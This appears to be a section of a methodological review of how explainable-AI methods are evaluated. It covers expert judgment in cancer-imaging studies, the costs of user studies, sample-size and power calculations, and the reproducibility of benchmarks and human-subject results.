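Medical researchers seem to rely more on people and less on metrics. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies that applied explanation methods to scans of tumours. Nearly half of these studies (178) had no reported check of the explanations. Among the other 193 studies, 104 relied on experts or other users, 74 on a mixture of approaches, 10 on quantitative metrics and 8 on clinical knowledge, with a few counted in more than one group.

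Experts or users judged the explanations in at least 28% of the studies, a higher share than at the AI conferences, probably in part because many of these teams already include doctors. But a doctor's approval is evidence only that an explanation is plausible, and few of the studies relied on a metric that might have tested whether it was faithful.

Medical experts have little time to spare. In *Evaluation of Explainable AI by Medical Experts*, Babakov, Rezgova and colleagues found 42 studies from 2018 to 2023 in which medical professionals evaluated explanations. About 25 of these had ten participants or fewer. In 24 studies, the professionals only gave opinions or did similar tasks in place of making decisions about patients' data. In the other 18, they made such decisions.

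### What each way costs

Informal inspection takes a researcher a few minutes. The other ways cost more, and the price depends mainly on whose time the researchers need. Loakman and Lin (2024), in *ReproHum #0087-01*, paid three doctoral students £15 each to rank explanations of fact checks. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) describes an online experiment in which 320 crowd workers received $6.10 each. The table compares these payments with what human marks would cost at the rates DeYoung and colleagues paid:

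| Work | Who did it | Time | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking three explanations for each of 40 claims | 3 doctoral students | 1.25 hours each | £45 |
| An experiment with six conditions | 320 crowd workers | 15 minutes each | $1,952 |
| Marking the reasons in 200 film reviews | A freelancer | 5 minutes per review | About $140 |
| Marking the reasons in 125 articles on clinical trials | A medical professional | 31 minutes per article | About $1,600 |

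These sums exclude platform fees and the researchers' work, such as designing the interface, running a pilot and obtaining ethical approval. The studies also did not produce equivalent evidence. The cheapest one in the table collected opinions on a single criterion.

There are hardly any published figures on what doctors are paid to evaluate explanations. Of the 42 studies in Babakov and colleagues' survey, one stated a sum, two relied on volunteers, one offered co-authorship, and the rest didn't discuss payment.

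The costs of a benchmark with planted causes are the labour of designing it and the computing time for training the networks. Published prices for these are hard to find. If training one network took an hour on a processor that rents for $2 an hour, training 100 networks, as Zhou and colleagues did for their bird photographs, would cost $200.

Once researchers have a benchmark or a set of human marks, testing another explanation method takes little more than computing time, but in a user study they have to pay people again for each new method. Nauta and colleagues cite the argument that small changes to a method's settings can easily produce thousands of different explanations, far more than people could test.

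Researchers have tried to save money by replacing the participants with language models. In *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024) repeated a user study of two kinds of explanation, using seven language models in place of people. The models reproduced most of the original conclusions, but some matched people better than others, and the results also depended on settings such as the models' memory. The researchers could tell which models did well because they already had the human results, but a new study that used only models would have no human results to compare them with.

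### How many judgments a study needs

Suppose people can tell whether a network's answer is right 60% of the time without an explanation, and researchers want to find out whether an explanation raises this to 65%. They compare two groups, use the usual 5% threshold for significance, and want an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. This chance is the study's power. The number of independent judgments they need in each group is

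n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that threshold and that power. With p₁ = 0.60 and p₂ = 0.65, this gives

n = 7.85 × (0.24 + 0.2275) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,470

Judgments by the same person are not independent, because some people are better at the task than others. If each person gives m judgments, and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, researchers must multiply n, the sample size for independent judgments, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 20 judgments per person and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95. Each group then needs about 2,870 judgments, or 144 people.

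Paying the 288 participants $6.10 each would cost about $1,760, which many research teams can afford. Running the study with radiologists would be nearly impossible, because it would require 288 of them and, at five minutes per judgment, about 480 hours of their time.

The number of people needed rises steeply as the expected benefit shrinks. Under the same assumptions, a study needs 35 people per group to distinguish 60% from 70%, but nearly 600 per group to distinguish 60% from 62.5%.

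Many published studies are too small to detect a modest benefit. *OpenHEXAI* (2024), which presents software for running user studies, includes an experiment with about 30 people per group and 20 decisions per person. At a correlation of 0.05, a study of that size can reliably detect a difference of about 11 percentage points, but not 5. A study with ten doctors per group and ten cases per doctor could reliably detect only a rise from 60% to about 81% or more. If the same ten doctors judged ten cases with explanations and ten without, as in most medical studies, the study could detect a rise to about 78%, because differences between doctors would partly cancel out.

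A large number of judgments can therefore be misleading. *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) collected 5,120 judgments about a system that answers questions about images. Half came from 80 people who saw explanations and half from 80 who did not, with each person giving 32. If judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the 2,560 in each group would carry about as much information as 1,000 independent judgments.

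The number of test cases also affects how far results generalize. If all 288 people judge the same 20 scans, the study can show precisely how the explanation affects decisions about those scans, but not whether it would help with other scans. *OpenHEXAI* reduces this problem by giving each person 20 cases chosen at random from 200.

### Repeating inspections and benchmarks

An informal inspection is hard to repeat because it has no fixed procedure. A second team may choose other examples and form a different impression, and neither team could show that the other was wrong. Researchers could at least publish their model, their code and the rule they used to choose examples, so that others could draw a new sample.

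The code is often unavailable. Fotopoulos and colleagues report that only 65 of the 371 cancer-imaging studies shared theirs. *The Illusion of Competence* was meant to include other systems that explain their answers, but some of the code was missing or did not run, and some authors could not supply their models' outputs. These problems also prevent others from checking benchmark scores.

A second team with the code, the trained network and the settings should be able to reproduce a benchmark score almost exactly. But the score may change if they retrain the network, because training starts from random weights and the new network may rely on different features. Nauta and colleagues cite a proposal that two networks trained from different random starting points should receive the same explanation only if they follow the same reasoning, since a faithful explanation should reflect any difference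 in reasoning. Their review lists only two papers that tested whether networks with identical outputs received the same explanation.

Training several networks shows how much a method's score varies between training runs. If the standard deviation is 0.05, a lead of 0.03 on one network is weak evidence that the method will also lead on the next. Averaging over ten runs reduces the standard error to 0.05/√10, or about 0.016.

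Settings can change a result even when the network stays the same. Integrated Gradients failed Zhang and colleagues' test with a black baseline and passed with a grey one, so another team using the default would have reached the opposite verdict. In Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey, 9 of the 34 people said it was unclear to them which setting to choose.

### Repeating studies with people

Loakman and Lin ran their ranking study to check a 2020 study by Atanasova and colleagues. In both studies, three people ranked three explanations of each fact check by how well each covered the important points. A human fact-checker wrote one explanation, a model that learned to explain and to judge claims at the same time produced another, and a model that learned only to explain produced the third.

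On average, raters in both studies ranked the three sources of explanations in the same order. For the 40 claims common to both studies, the average ranks in the original were 1.47 for the human explanation, 1.69 for the jointly trained model and 1.88 for the other model. In the repeat they were 1.58, 1.83 and 2.03. Raters within each study often disagreed, and one of the new raters preferred the jointly trained model's explanations to the human ones. Averaging over 40 claims and three people evidently reduced the effect of this disagreement enough for the order to repeat. The repeat covered only one of the original criteria, so results on the others might not repeat as well.

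This was a close repetition, with the same explanations and nearly the same instructions. Results are less stable when the task changes. In the *OpenHEXAI* experiment, people judged either credit risks or the cases of criminal defendants, with the help of a model and one of four explanation methods. The table gives the share of right decisions:

| What people saw | Credit | Defendants |
|---|---|---|
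| The case only | 49.7% | 53.3% |
| The case and the model's prediction | 62.4% | 54.5% |
| The same, with SmoothGrad | 55.2% | 52.8% |
| The same, with LIME | 60.2% | 58.0% |
| The same, with Integrated Gradients | 73.7% | 56.8% |
| The same, with SHAP | 75.8% | 57.0% |

SHAP's benefit varied widely between the two datasets, with accuracy rising by 13.4 percentage points on credit but only 2.5 points on defendants. The published standard errors are about 2 points per group, which is consistent with treating all the decisions as independent. If decisions by the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the standard errors would be nearly 3 points. Even then, the gain on credit is unlikely to be due to chance, while the gain on defendants could easily be. The model for defendants was right only 59.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for credit, so it could help less with any explanation.

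Results are similarly inconsistent across many user studies. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a survey by Rong and colleagues in which results for trust, usability, understanding and performance often conflicted. *A qualitative field study on explainable AI for lay users* (2024) summarises a review of 97 user studies, apparently the same one. The finding that repeats best in that review is that explanations make people feel they understand a system, which is an impression and not a measure of their performance. Whether explanations increase trust or satisfaction remained unclear.

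Some of the conflicting results are probably due to chance. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of user studies of saliency maps, notes that almost half of the studies reported no statistical analysis. Babakov and colleagues found no statistical test in 29 of the 42 medical studies they reviewed. None of the 42 teams had registered their plans in advance. Doing so makes it harder to choose the most favourable analysis after seeing the data.

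Other conflicting results may reflect real differences between groups of people. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) suggests that many inconsistencies arise because one study recruits crowd workers and another recruits data scientists. It recommends that researchers report how much their participants know about the subject, AI and data analysis. Most studies that report expertise only ask participants to rate their own knowledge, so this idea is hard to test on existing results.

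Baer and colleagues released their participants' anonymised answers, along with the programs that generated the test items and analysed the results. Another team can use these to check the analysis without paying new participants, or to give the same task to a different group and compare the results.
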